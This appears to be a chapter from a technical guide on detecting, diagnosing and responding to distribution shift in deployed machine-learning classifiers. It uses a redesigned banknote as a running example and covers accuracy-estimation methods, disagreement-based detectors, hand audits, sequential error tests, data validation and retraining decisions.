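Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Without assumptions about the classifier, we can work out its accuracy on new data only if the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together fully determine how the correct answers depend on the inputs. So no single method can work for every kind of shift.

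Even knowing that the change is either a covariate shift or a label shift is not enough to tell whether accuracy has fallen, if we don't know which it is. Suppose half the notes are 10s, which all look red, and half are 20s, a fifth of which are so dirty that they also look red. A machine that calls every red note a 10 and every other note a 20 is wrong on 10% of notes. One week, the share of red notes rises from 60% to 80%. If this is a label shift, 75% of the notes are now 10s and the error rate has halved to 5%. If it is a covariate shift, a sixth of the red notes are still 20s, as before, and the error rate has risen to 13.3%.

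In practice, people often have extra knowledge that rules out one of the worlds. For example, anyone who can see the numeral "10" on the blue note knows what it is worth. The methods below do not use such knowledge, so the operator has to judge whether the methods' assumptions are reasonable for the change.

### Estimates based on confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence on the new inputs. This assumes that the model is still calibrated, but distribution shift often makes calibration worse. A slightly better estimate is the accuracy measured on old data minus any fall in average confidence since then. Suppose the model's average confidence is 0.998 on old notes and 0.996 on the blue 10s it misreads. If blue 10s make up 2% of the notes, the overall average falls by only 0.004 percentage points, so the estimated accuracy barely changes.

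Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which takes three steps:

1. Run the model on labelled old data that it did not train on, and measure its error rate.
2. Find the threshold $t$ at which the share of these inputs with a confidence below $t$ equals the error rate.
3. Run the model on the new inputs. The share with a confidence below $t$ is the estimated error rate.

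If the model misreads 50 of 10,000 old notes, the threshold goes just above the 50 lowest confidences. These need not belong to the misread notes, since only the totals have to match. The method assumes that the number of new notes below the same threshold will also match the number misread.

After applying temperature scaling to the models, the researchers compared ATC with average confidence and with a disagreement method. The latter trains the same network twice, with different random choices, and estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which the two copies disagree. The ATC figures below use entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, instead of confidence. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

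| New data | Average confidence | Two copies | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected ImageNet photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, unseen kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, unseen kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC's estimates were the most accurate in every row, but the last two rows are the most relevant to a redesign. In those rows, the classes were the same as in training, but the new images showed kinds that the training data lacked, as if a model had been trained on some breeds of dog and tested on others. A redesigned 20 is likewise a new kind of 20, and ATC's estimates on such data were off by 11 to 18 points. Even its smaller errors on other data are about as large as the two-point fall in the banknote example, though they might shrink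 if only a few inputs had changed.

Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple model with two features, one that always indicates the right class and one that usually does, rather like a banknote's numeral and its colour. ATC estimates accuracy correctly if only the second feature's link to the class changes. It can overestimate accuracy if the reliable feature becomes weaker, for example because the strongest signals disappear.

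With the blue 10, ATC's estimate depends on its threshold. Suppose 0.5% of old notes have a confidence below 0.98, so ATC sets its threshold there. Every blue 10 has a confidence of 0.996, so ATC counts them all as correct. Its estimate rises from 99.50% to 99.51%, while true accuracy falls to 97.5%.

### Training models to disagree

Two copies of a network trained on the same old notes will probably both learn that blue means 20, so they will give the same wrong answer for the blue 10. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, therefore train new models to disagree with the one in use. Their method, Detectron, tests whether a model can fit the old data and still give a different answer.

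Detectron takes a small batch of unlabelled new inputs and trains another model of the same type as the original. The new model has to give the correct answers on the old training data while disagreeing with the original as often as possible on the batch. For each input $x$ in the batch, it tries to reduce

$$\tilde{\ell} = -\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c \neq f(x)} \log \hat{y}_c$$

where $N$ is the number of classes, $f(x)$ is the original model's answer and $\hat{y}_c$ is the new model's probability for class $c$. The loss is lowest when the new model gives no probability to the original answer and equal probabilities to all the others.

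Agreement on the old data takes priority. With 50 new inputs, each disagreement is weighted 1/51, so disagreeing on the whole batch counts for less than getting one more training example right. Detectron then trains up to four more models, each to disagree on the inputs where no earlier model has, and records the share of the batch on which at least one model disagreed. It repeats the procedure on 100 batches of old data to measure how much disagreement is normal, and raises an alarm if the new batch's share is higher than those of 95% of the old batches. A second version uses the entropy of the models' averaged probabilities instead of counting disagreements.

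Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, developed a successor called D3M, which needs neither retraining nor the old training data once the system is in use. Its last layer describes a range of possible models. D3M draws many of them, finds the one that disagrees most with the average answer, and compares that disagreement with values recorded on old data.

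The table shows how often each method detected a real shift that lowered accuracy, with 10 and with 50 inputs. The first row is black box shift detection, the test on class probabilities.

| Method | New CIFAR-10 photographs | Tissue slides from another hospital | Heart patients at other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 7%, 12% | 16%, 87% | 13%, 46% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37%, 83% | 97%, 96% | 24%, 82% |
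| Detectron, entropy | 35%, 92% | 97%, 100% | 45%, 100% |
| D3M | 40%, 74% | 89%, 99% | 38%, 69% |

D3M's results varied widely between runs, especially on the heart data. The comparison also favours it, since Nguyen and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, while the other rows come from tests at 5%. Its main advantage, apart from needing less computation, is that it raises few alarms about harmless changes. A model trained on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days lost little or no performance in later years. D3M usually raised no alarm on the later records, while other methods raised more false alarms.

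*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) proposes a different loss for Detectron on problems with more than two classes. In a version of the heart data with five levels of disease, Detectron detected the shift significantly better with this loss than with the original at every sample size tested.

Unlike the estimates based on confidence, Detectron could detect the blue 10. No old note combines blue with the numeral "10", so a new model can learn to classify that combination as a 10 without making extra mistakes on the old data. D3M is less likely to succeed because its versions differ only in the last layer. If the earlier layers have largely discarded the numeral, no version can use it.

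But Detectron might raise the same alarm about a new blue 20 that the classifier reads correctly, if the old data also allow another answer. It detects inputs whose answer the old data do not settle, which is a good reason to check them but does not prove an error. Both methods also assume that the correct answer for any given input has not changed. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M can miss some harmful shifts almost every time at a low false-alarm rate, however many inputs it receives, particularly when the original model is poorly trained.

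Every input in these experiments came from the new source, but a batch of 50 banknotes might contain only one new note. Disagreement on that note would add only two percentage points to the batch's disagreement rate. Detectron would therefore be more useful to an operator who ran it on a group of notes that already looked unusual.

### The suitability filter

Most tests assume that nothing is wrong until the data show otherwise, so a small sample usually produces no alarm. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite assumption, that accuracy has fallen by more than a margin $m$. It calls the model "suitable" only if the data contradict this, and otherwise the result is "inconclusive".

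The filter computes 12 numbers from the model's outputs for each input, including the confidence, the energy and the gap between the two highest scores. A small second model, trained on labelled old data, uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the first model's answer is right. The filter averages these probabilities separately over the old test data and the new inputs, then compares the two averages with a statistical test.

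Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images from different years and regions, with a margin of zero. In about 8,400 of them, accuracy was more than three percentage points lower on the new images, and the filter never classified the model as suitable. It occasionally made mistakes when the fall was smaller, and the fall in the banknote example is two points.

The filter assumes that the second model's probabilities are as accurate on the new data as on the old. Pouget and colleagues state that the filter can offer no guarantee if this assumption fails. The filter would probably label the classifier suitable for the blue 10, since all 12 numbers come from the outputs of a model that is confidently wrong.

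They recommend collecting a small labelled sample of the new data from time to time and adjusting the margin:

$$m' = m + \Delta_{\text{old}} - \Delta_{\text{new}}$$

Here each $\Delta$ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy. Suppose the filter estimates 99.5% on both old and new notes, and labels show that this is correct for the old notes but that accuracy on the new ones is 97.5%. With a margin of one point, the adjusted margin is $1 + 0 - 2 = -1$. The classifier would now pass only if its estimated accuracy were at least a point higher on the new notes than on the old ones. Since the two estimates are equal, the filter no longer approves it. This correction depends entirely on the labels.

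### Checking a random sample by hand

A person who knows the new designs can label a stored banknote image with its value in a few seconds. An audit compares these labels with the machine's answers on a random sample of images.

In the example with 2% new notes, the error rate rises from 0.5% to about 2.49%. Suppose the auditor wants a 90% chance of detecting this rise, with a one-sided false-alarm rate of 5%. The earlier formula for counting low-confidence notes, with 1.645 in place of 3.09, then gives a sample of about 250 labelled notes. The auditor would raise an alarm at four or more errors. By an exact calculation, this rule has an 87% chance of detecting the rise with 250 notes and a 90% chance with about 270. At ten seconds a note, labelling the sample takes about 45 minutes.

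The audit works just as well when the classifier is completely confident, because it does not use the classifier's confidence. It also shows which notes the machine misread, as well as how many. About five of the 250 notes would have the new design, and if the machine had misread all five, an auditor could identify the problem with little need for a statistical test.

### Choosing which notes to check

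In a random sample, 98% of the labelling effort goes to old notes. An auditor who can select notes by their design needs far fewer labels. The table uses the same limits for false alarms and detection.

| Share of new notes misread | Labels needed, random sample | Labels needed, new design only |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 250 | 1 |
| 30% | About 1,800 | 7 |

The numbers in the last column are small because errors on familiar notes are rare. If the machine read the new design as accurately as the old ones, the chance of at least one error in seven notes would be about 3%. An auditor should still check a few dozen notes, in different orientations and conditions, to find out how often the machine fails and in which circumstances.

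To estimate overall accuracy from such a sample, the auditor weights the accuracy $a_g$ in each group of notes by the group's share $w_g$ of the traffic:

$$a = \sum_g w_g\, a_g$$

Simply averaging all the labels would exaggerate the problem, since the sample contains far more new notes than the machine normally receives.

When nobody has announced a change, the auditor does not know which design to look for. A clustering algorithm, which sorts inputs into groups of similar ones, can help. If the new notes make up only 0.2% of the traffic, a random sample of 250 has a 61% chance of containing none. The auditor could instead use the algorithm to divide recent notes into 50 clusters and label five from each. This also takes 250 labels, but five of them will go to the new design if it has its own cluster.

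The clusters should come from raw measurements or the network's internal features. Grouping by predicted denomination would put the blue 10s among the much more numerous 20s, where a sample of five labelled notes would probably include none of them.

### Tracking the error rate as labels arrive

An audit measures accuracy at one time, but an operator may also get a few labels at a time on a continuing basis, often late. When staff empty a cash machine, they can compare the cash with the machine's records. If a machine takes 100 notes a day and misreads two blue 10s as 20s, its records will exceed the cash by 20 a day, or 140 a week. The comparison costs almost nothing extra, but it does not identify the misread notes, and errors in opposite directions cancel out.

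Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test for labels of individual inputs that arrive over time. The operator first uses labelled old data to calculate an upper limit $U$ on the old error rate, and chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for how much worse the error rate may get. After each new label or batch of labels, the test calculates a lower limit $L_t$ on the new error rate and raises an alarm if

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

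The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence, a series of limits that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. The operator can therefore check after every label while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below, say, 5%. Late labels do not invalidate the test, but it cannot raise an alarm until enough have arrived. The labelled inputs must also be representative of the rest.

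The tolerance has to suit the system. Podkopaev and Ramdas used 5 or 10 percentage points in their experiments, which is too large to trigger an alarm for a two-point fall in accuracy. If the system made 50 errors on 10,000 old notes and the operator tolerates a rise of half a percentage point, an exact calculation gives a $U$ of 0.66%. The alarm level is then 1.16%, well below the new error rate of 2.49%. Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how rare errors are, would give an alarm level of about 2.4%, and detecting the change would take far more labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas likewise found that limits that account for the data's variability detect harmful shifts sooner.

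The test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. After 10,000 labelled notes with an error rate of 0.5%, it would take nearly 5,000 more at 2.49% for the average to reach 1.16%, or about 20 weeks at 250 labels a week. The researchers solve this by starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The operator then has to accept an occasional false alarm, as with CUSUM. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, larger rises in the error rate are detected sooner on average.

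In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a second model to produce synthetic labels for the unlabelled inputs, and a small set of true labels to correct for its mistakes. Their method limits false alarms without assumptions about the shift. If the second model also mistakes blue 10s for 20s, the synthetic labels add little, and detection depends on the true ones. A second model that reads only the numeral would be more useful, because it would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

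### What users notice

User complaints also provide labels, free of charge. Nurses' complaints revealed the surge in sepsis alerts in 2020. But users can report only the errors they notice, and those who gain from an error, such as a customer whose blue 10 is counted as a 20, may not report it.

Blind users of a phone app have more reason to report a wrong value, but may not know that it is wrong. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) examines how often 12 blind and low-vision people noticed an app's mistakes. At home, each participant went through 15 products twice, including Coke and Diet Coke, photographing each one with an app that named the product or said "Don't know" when its confidence was low. Each time the app gave a name, participants judged whether it was right and said how sure they were.

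The app was right 76% of the time. On average, participants noticed 49% of its errors. They did not improve with practice, noticing 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they missed an error, they were certain or very certain of their judgement 84% of the time. Most did not find it difficult to identify errors.

The sample was small, and individual results varied a lot. People could well notice a smaller share of errors with banknotes. Participants knew the app might be wrong and had to judge every answer, whereas in interviews many said they never checked the apps they normally used. One said of Seeing AI, "if it says it's a $5 bill, I believe it". Participants could also use weight and texture to tell chicken broth from diced tomatoes, while two banknotes of similar size give a blind person much less information by touch.

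Complaints can also be mistaken. On average, each participant correctly noticed 3.17 errors and wrongly rejected 0.83 correct answers, so about a fifth of the answers they rejected were correct. Someone therefore has to check the image behind a complaint before using the complaint as a label.

The number of complaints is an even worse guide to the error rate. If an app gives 1,000 wrong values, and users notice 500 and report 2% of those, the developer receives ten complaints. A rise from ten to twenty could mean twice as many errors or more users. Complaints may even fall as the error rate rises, as could have happened with face recognition when people wore masks.

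The developer can learn which design to test from a single confirmed complaint about a new note, without waiting for more users to notice the problem.

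## Finding the cause and limiting the damage

An operator who knows a machine is making more mistakes still has to find out why, and customers may keep losing money in the meantime. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people in 11 countries who work on machine-learning systems. About 40% said finding and fixing a problem took from three days to more than a week.

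The right repair depends on the cause. A dirty sensor needs cleaning, while a new banknote calls for new training data. If the operator retrains the model on images from a dirty sensor, the errors may return as soon as somebody cleans it.

### Alarms that nobody reads

An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers who run machine-learning systems. One guessed that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and said that engineers typically ignored most of them. Others also complained of false alarms, and some teams had silenced their alerts. At one company, new engineers panicked during their first two turns on call because they did not know where to look. New engineers there now follow an experienced colleague until they know the usual patterns.

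*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem at Meta. An alert went off when the share of filled-in values for any input dropped by more than 30%. It produced so many false alarms that engineers silenced it and eventually abandoned the method.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reports that repeated alerts with no clear action attached can lead teams to ignore monitoring or switch it off. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 publications and web pages. Difficulty locating a cause was the most common problem, reported in 31 of them, while 15 reported poor alerts or badly chosen limits. Only nine of the 78 that presented a monitoring method or tool had evaluated it in live use, so there is little evidence about which tools would help.

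A stricter test raises fewer false alarms but misses more real changes. In Singh's simulations, a domain classifier raised almost no false alarms with 200 or more records a day, but it detected even the largest shift on at most 46% of days.

Sending fewer alerts with more information in each is probably better. If a new note reaches 1,000 machines, staff need one message that gives the number of machines affected, the denominations they reported and a few images. Merging alerts that have the same cause is still an unsolved problem, according to the review by Naveed and colleagues.

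### A change in the world or a fault in the data

*Jenga* (2021) reports that errors in working systems frequently come from programming mistakes in the software that prepares the data, rather than from changes in the world. These mistakes are often quick to check for, so an operator should look for them first.

Colyer's *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems* summarises an example from Google, which retrained one of its models every day on the previous day's queries. For some queries, a request for one piece of data began to fail and return the error code −1. The input could be any whole number, so −1 did not look wrong. The code entered the training data, and the model learned from it and performed worse on the affected queries.

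Google's remedy was data validation, which checks each batch of data against a written list of expected properties, called a schema. Software drafts the schema from existing data, and engineers correct it. A schema for a banknote validator might include these checks:

| Check | Example | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Every image has the expected size and number of colour channels | A new camera |
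| Range | Every note is between 100 and 180 millimetres long | Software that now reports tenths of a millimetre |
| Missing values | Every note has an infrared reading | A dead sensor |
| Permitted values | The software version is on the list of known versions | An unannounced update |

The check for missing values has to run before defaults replace them. *Deequ*, a paper from Amazon on data quality, points out that developers commonly replace missing entries with a default value. If the default for infrared brightness is zero, a dead sensor will make every note look dark, and no value will appear to be missing.

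Google also compares batches. For each input, it finds the value whose share has changed most and raises an alert if the change exceeds a limit, such as one percentage point. Engineers had found the standard statistical distances hard to interpret, but this measure identifies a value to investigate, which in the outage would have been −1. Over one 30-day period, Google's teams fixed most of the anomalies that data validation found. That is a much better record than that of Meta's 30% alert, although the difference may have other causes.

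A sensor that gets dirty slowly can pass all these checks because its readings stay within the permitted range. To look for the cause, the operator can run stored images from before the alarm through the current software. If the answers differ from the recorded ones, the software has changed. The operator can also feed a test deck, a fixed set of notes with known earlier readings, through the machine. Different readings suggest that the sensor has changed, provided the test notes have not become worn. If both experiments give the old results, the notes that customers insert have probably changed.

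Engineers should find the cause before retraining a model. Shankar and colleagues give the example of an app release that breaks the sound, after which a model is retrained on the faulty audio. When engineers repair the sound, the model's performance drops again because the model has adapted to the fault. The usual accuracy test would not prevent this, since the held-back data probably contain the same fault.

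### Locating the change

Suppose the share of notes flagged as doubtful across 1,000 equally busy machines rises from 1% to 1.8%. Eight machines with sensors so dirty that every note is flagged would cause this rise. A new note that makes up 2% of the cash at every machine would also cause it if the classifier flags 40% of the new notes. Sorting the machines by their share of flagged notes shows whether eight machines are at 100% and the rest are normal, or the increase is spread across the network.

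The operator can group notes in the same way by place, date, software version and predicted denomination. The table lists the patterns to expect, which are inferred from how cash circulates, not measured.

| Cause | Machines affected | Timing | Notes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty or failing sensor | One | Sudden or gradual | Usually all denominations |
| Software update | All those with the new version | When each machine installs it | Often several denominations |
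| New banknote | First those near the banks that issue it, then the whole network | From the issue date, with a steady rise | Mostly those read as one or two denominations |
| Counterfeits | A few, often close together | Sudden | Usually one denomination |

Grouping by machine and date solved the case of the Grampian X-ray machines.

Among 1,000 machines, a few will look bad on any given day by chance, so before sending an engineer, the operator should check whether the same ones look bad the next day.

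Once the operator has found the affected group, someone should look at the images. If the doubtful notes are clustered first, that person needs to look at only a few from each cluster. A new design is easy to recognise, and so is a smear in the same place on every image. One engineer interviewed by Shankar and colleagues described a weekly meeting where three people went through a queue of failed predictions.

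The doubtful notes will not include those misread with high confidence, such as the blue 10 read as a 20, so the operator has to check accepted notes too, starting with machines whose recorded totals exceed the cash they hold.

Looking at examples is less helpful when the inputs are thousands of columns of numbers. One model at Meta had more than 10,000 inputs, and on the day its performance dropped, most of them had at least one unusual statistic. Several days of searching had not revealed the cause. Meta's new method, GATE, summarises each input with six daily statistics, such as the average and the share of values that are filled in, and groups inputs that tend to change together. For this model, many inputs in the most unusual group had names related to audio, which pointed to an audio bug. In tests on two Instagram datasets, GATE's alerts were on average 2.1 times as precise as those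 of an earlier method.

Statistical tests can also help find the affected group. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first tests whether any subgroup has lost a lot of accuracy, then looks for a small set of variables that could explain the loss. An expert still has to verify which of them is the cause.

### Dividing a loss of accuracy between causes

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method that divides a loss of accuracy between changed inputs and changed answers. Call the old data $P$ and the new data $Q$, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's error rates on inputs like $x$ in each period. The two error rates are comparable only for inputs that occur in both periods, so the method constructs a shared distribution $S$ that gives most weight to inputs common in both:

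$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

The rise in the error rate is then the sum of three parts:

$$\underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}} \;+\; \underbrace{E_S[R_Q]-E_S[R_P]}_{\text{changed answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{new inputs}}$$

Here $E_S[R_P]$, for example, is the average of the old error rates over the shared distribution. Take a machine with these invented figures:

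| | Share before | Share after | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean notes, old design | 90% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Worn notes, old design | 10% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| New design | 0% | 10% | Unknown | 50% |

The overall error rate rises from 0.5% to 6%. The shared distribution is 85.5% clean notes and 14.5% worn notes, and its error rate is 0.72% in both periods. Harder familiar notes therefore account for 0.22 percentage points of the 5.5-point rise, new inputs for 5.28, and changed answers for none.

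With real images, the operator can train a domain classifier on equal amounts of old and new data instead of defining such groups. The operator then weights each old input by the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new input by the probability that it is old. This gives the most weight to notes that could come from either period.

The method requires correct answers for a sample from each period, and some overlap between the inputs in the two periods. A new design has no earlier error rate for comparison, so the method cannot separate the two causes and assigns the whole loss to new inputs.

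The result also depends on how the operator describes the inputs. If the operator uses the complete image, the blue 10 is a new input. If the operator uses only the network's internal features, and these have lost the numeral, the blue 10 looks like an old 20 whose correct answer has changed. This apparent change would be a useful warning that retraining only the last layer will not be enough.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that predict from census data whether a person has a job. One model, trained only on people aged 25 or under, was 66% accurate on the general population. The method attributed the drop in accuracy mainly to new inputs, and training on all ages raised accuracy to 73%. Another model's training data included some older people, but too few. The method attributed more of this model's drop to familiar inputs, and reweighting the existing examples raised accuracy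 from 69% to 80%. The researchers created these shifts themselves, so they knew which answers to expect.

A simpler approach is to test one cause at a time. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) does this for credit-risk models. It tests for a change in the mix of borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attributes any remaining deterioration to the model itself. But some of that remaining deterioration could also come from a data fault that the earlier tests missed.

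A person looking at ten banknote images will usually find the cause sooner than any of these methods. The methods are more useful for hospital or loan records, where nobody can see the change.

### Stopping the losses in the meantime

An operator can limit the damage before knowing the full cause. The table compares the options for the blue 10, which the classifier reads as a 20 with a confidence of 0.996.

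| Measure | Main cost | Would it stop the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | More ordinary notes come back | Only if the threshold is at least 0.996 |
| Human review of doubtful notes | Staff time and delays | No, because the classifier is not in doubt |
| Older or simpler system | More errors or refusals on familiar notes | Only if it relies less on colour |
| Switching off the affected class | Every genuine 20 comes back | Yes |
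| Switching off the machine | No service | Yes |
| Warning users | Little, but many people will miss the warning | Sometimes |

A stricter threshold is quick to apply, but even a small increase can roughly double the number of genuine notes refused, as it did in the test by Schulte and colleagues.

Human review is practical if it covers only doubtful notes. If a network takes 100,000 notes a day and flags 1.8% as doubtful, staff would have 1,800 images to check, which would take five hours at ten seconds each. To catch the blue 10s misread as 20s, they would have to check every note read as a 20. If these are 32% of all notes, the work would take 89 hours a day.

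The operator has to switch off the class the machine reports, which here is 20s, because the machine misreads blue 10s as 20s. Suppose that 30% of all notes are genuine 20s and 2% are blue 10s, and that a refusal costs 50 cents and an error €10, as before. For every 100 notes, the machine would refuse 32, which would cost €16 and prevent two errors costing €20 in total. If only 1% of notes were blue 10s, the refusals would cost €15.50 and prevent a loss of only €10. Switching off the whole machine would cost €50 per 100 notes, far more than the errors would in either case.

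A narrow rule can take much less work. If 10s are shorter than 20s, the machine could return any note that it classifies as a 20 but that is only as long as a 10. An engineer interviewed by Shankar and colleagues added a rule of this kind when a model kept making mistakes with the name of Egypt's president, which has many spellings. The rule simply looked for similar spellings, so the training data didn't have to be relabelled. But such rules accumulate, and another engineer thought it too risky to remove them even after the model had improved. Each rule should therefore have an owner and a review date.

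Warnings work best when they reach people at the moment of the error. Whenever a phone app announces a 20, it could add that the note might be a new 10. This would be almost no inconvenience to sighted users and would give a blind user a reason to ask someone. A phone without the app update would not give the warning.

### Why the previous version may not help

Engineers often respond to a failure by restoring the previous version of the model. This works if the latest update caused the problem, for example because the model had trained on corrupted data. But if the faulty data are still arriving, the older model will receive them too.

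Going back to an older model does not help when the banknote has changed, because the older model has not seen the new note either. It could still read the note correctly by luck, if it relies more on the numeral. Some of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed keep a simpler model as a fallback, which has a better chance of reading the new note if it works differently.

The older version may also lack a capability that is now necessary. If the last update enabled the machine to read a redesigned 5, and a redesigned 10 then causes errors, undoing that update would leave the machine unable to read either note reliably.

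## Retraining on the new input without losing the old

If a new banknote is causing the errors, the lasting fix is to train the classifier on that note. The owner has to decide when to retrain, what data and classes to use, and how much of the network to change. The old notes usually stay in circulation for years, so the retrained model must still classify them correctly.

### When retraining is worth its cost

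Retraining takes engineers' time and computing power, and the new version may have faults of its own. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, weighs this against the cost of keeping an outdated model. If $p$ is the probability that the data have really changed, the owner should retrain when

$$p > \frac{\text{cost of retraining}}{\text{cost of not retraining after a real change}}$$

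In Katz's example, retraining costs about $1,000 and an outdated model costs $500 a day, so retraining is worthwhile if the model would otherwise stay outdated for more than two days. Katz recommends assuming a higher probability of change around known events, such as product launches. For an announced banknote, that probability is 1, so the decision depends only on the two costs.

Suppose a network accepts 100,000 notes a day, each error costs €10, and retraining and releasing a model costs €20,000. If the classifier misreads every new note and 0.2% of notes are new, the errors cost €2,000 a day and retraining pays for itself in ten days. If 2% are new, it pays for itself in one day.

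Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, extend the comparison to a series of decisions. Over $T$ periods, the total cost is

$$C = eN\left(\lambda R + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\right), \qquad \lambda = \frac{c}{eN}$$

where $c$ is the cost of retraining once, $e$ the cost of an error, $N$ the number of predictions per period, $R$ the number of retrainings and $\epsilon_t$ the error rate in period $t$. In the banknote example, $\lambda$ is 0.02, so retraining once costs as much as misreading 2% of a day's notes.

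They also prove that the best plan never includes more than $T - \sqrt{\lambda/L}$ retrainings, where $L$ is the largest possible difference between the error rates of two consecutive models on the same data. With ten periods, a $\lambda$ of 0.9 and an $L$ of one percentage point, the limit is about 0.5, so the owner should not retrain at all. A redesign makes $L$ much larger, because the last model trained before it may misread every new note, while the first one trained after it may read them all correctly.

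Their method forecasts the error rates of present and future models from those of past ones. It then compares pessimistic estimates of the total cost with and without retraining. On six of seven datasets, it had the lowest cost over a range of values of $\lambda$. An earlier cost-based method, CARA, did slightly better on the seventh. The table gives results for predicting whether Australian electricity prices would rise or fall.

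| Method | Retrainings when cheap ($\lambda=0.1$) | Total cost | Retrainings when expensive ($\lambda=0.9$) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain when a test detects a shift | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| Forecasting | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Best plan with perfect foresight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

The shift test triggered retraining equally often at both prices because it doesn't account for cost. Forecasting did better, but it needs a record of how earlier models' performance changed over time, and redesigns are too rare to provide one.

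### Schedules and triggers

Many teams retrain on a schedule. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared scheduled retraining with two triggers. One fires when the recent error rate passes a threshold, and the other uses ADWIN, a statistical test for a change in the error rate. Each method could retrain between 5 and 20 times during a simulated stream of 10,000 examples, and the correct answers began to change halfway through. The table gives the average accuracy after that point.

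| | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Old and new alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a schedule clearly outperformed retraining at an error threshold on abrupt and gradual changes, partly because chance fluctuations set off at least two thirds of the threshold's retrainings before anything had changed. When retraining was slow, the threshold could not trigger another so soon, so some retrainings were left for the real change, and the threshold method's accuracy after an abrupt change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%. The schedule's advantage therefore depends heavily on how well the developer tunes the threshold and on the fixed limit on retrainings.

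Other comparisons are more favorable to triggers. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), retraining after a detected change worked about as well as retraining at every interval. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) reports a trigger that nearly matched daily retraining on stock-market data while retraining 2% as often, but did much worse on heart recordings. In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), a policy that learned when to retrain beat schedules and fixed thresholds when the correct answers arrived late.

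Dasari also tested models that adjusted slightly after every example. In 54 comparisons, none of the retraining policies improved these models by a meaningful margin over never retraining them. But the models were simple, and they received the correct answer immediately after each prediction, which a cash machine does not.

For an announced banknote, the launch date is a better trigger for retraining than any of these, and the developer can plan backwards from it to leave time for testing and installation. After an unannounced change, the owner should retrain once somebody has confirmed the cause. A regular schedule is still useful against slow changes such as wear, as long as each retraining includes recent labelled images.

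### Reweighting the old images

Importance weighting, the standard remedy for covariate shift, reuses the developer's existing training data and weights each example by $Q(x)/P(x)$. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) explains that under label shift the weight depends only on the correct answer, so it becomes $Q(y)/P(y)$. If the share of 50s rises from 10% to 30%, each training image of a 50 gets a weight of 3 and every other image a weight of about 0.78.

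This works well when the training data include every kind of input now in use but in the wrong proportions, as with the census model of Cai and colleagues, which was trained on data with too few older people. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) extends the method to inputs so rare in the old data that their weights have no upper limit. But for a new design $P(x)$ is zero, so the weight is undefined.

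*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that in such cases the weighted loss is always lower than the true loss, because it leaves out the inputs that the training data lack. Weighting can still work by luck, as the paper shows with an example of red and blue points in four squares, two on the left and two on the right. The training data cover only the left squares, where the upper points are red and the lower ones blue. Weighting works very well if the right squares have the same pattern, but if their colours are reversed, accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. A redesigned note that keeps its main colour resembles the first case, and the blue 10 resembles the second.

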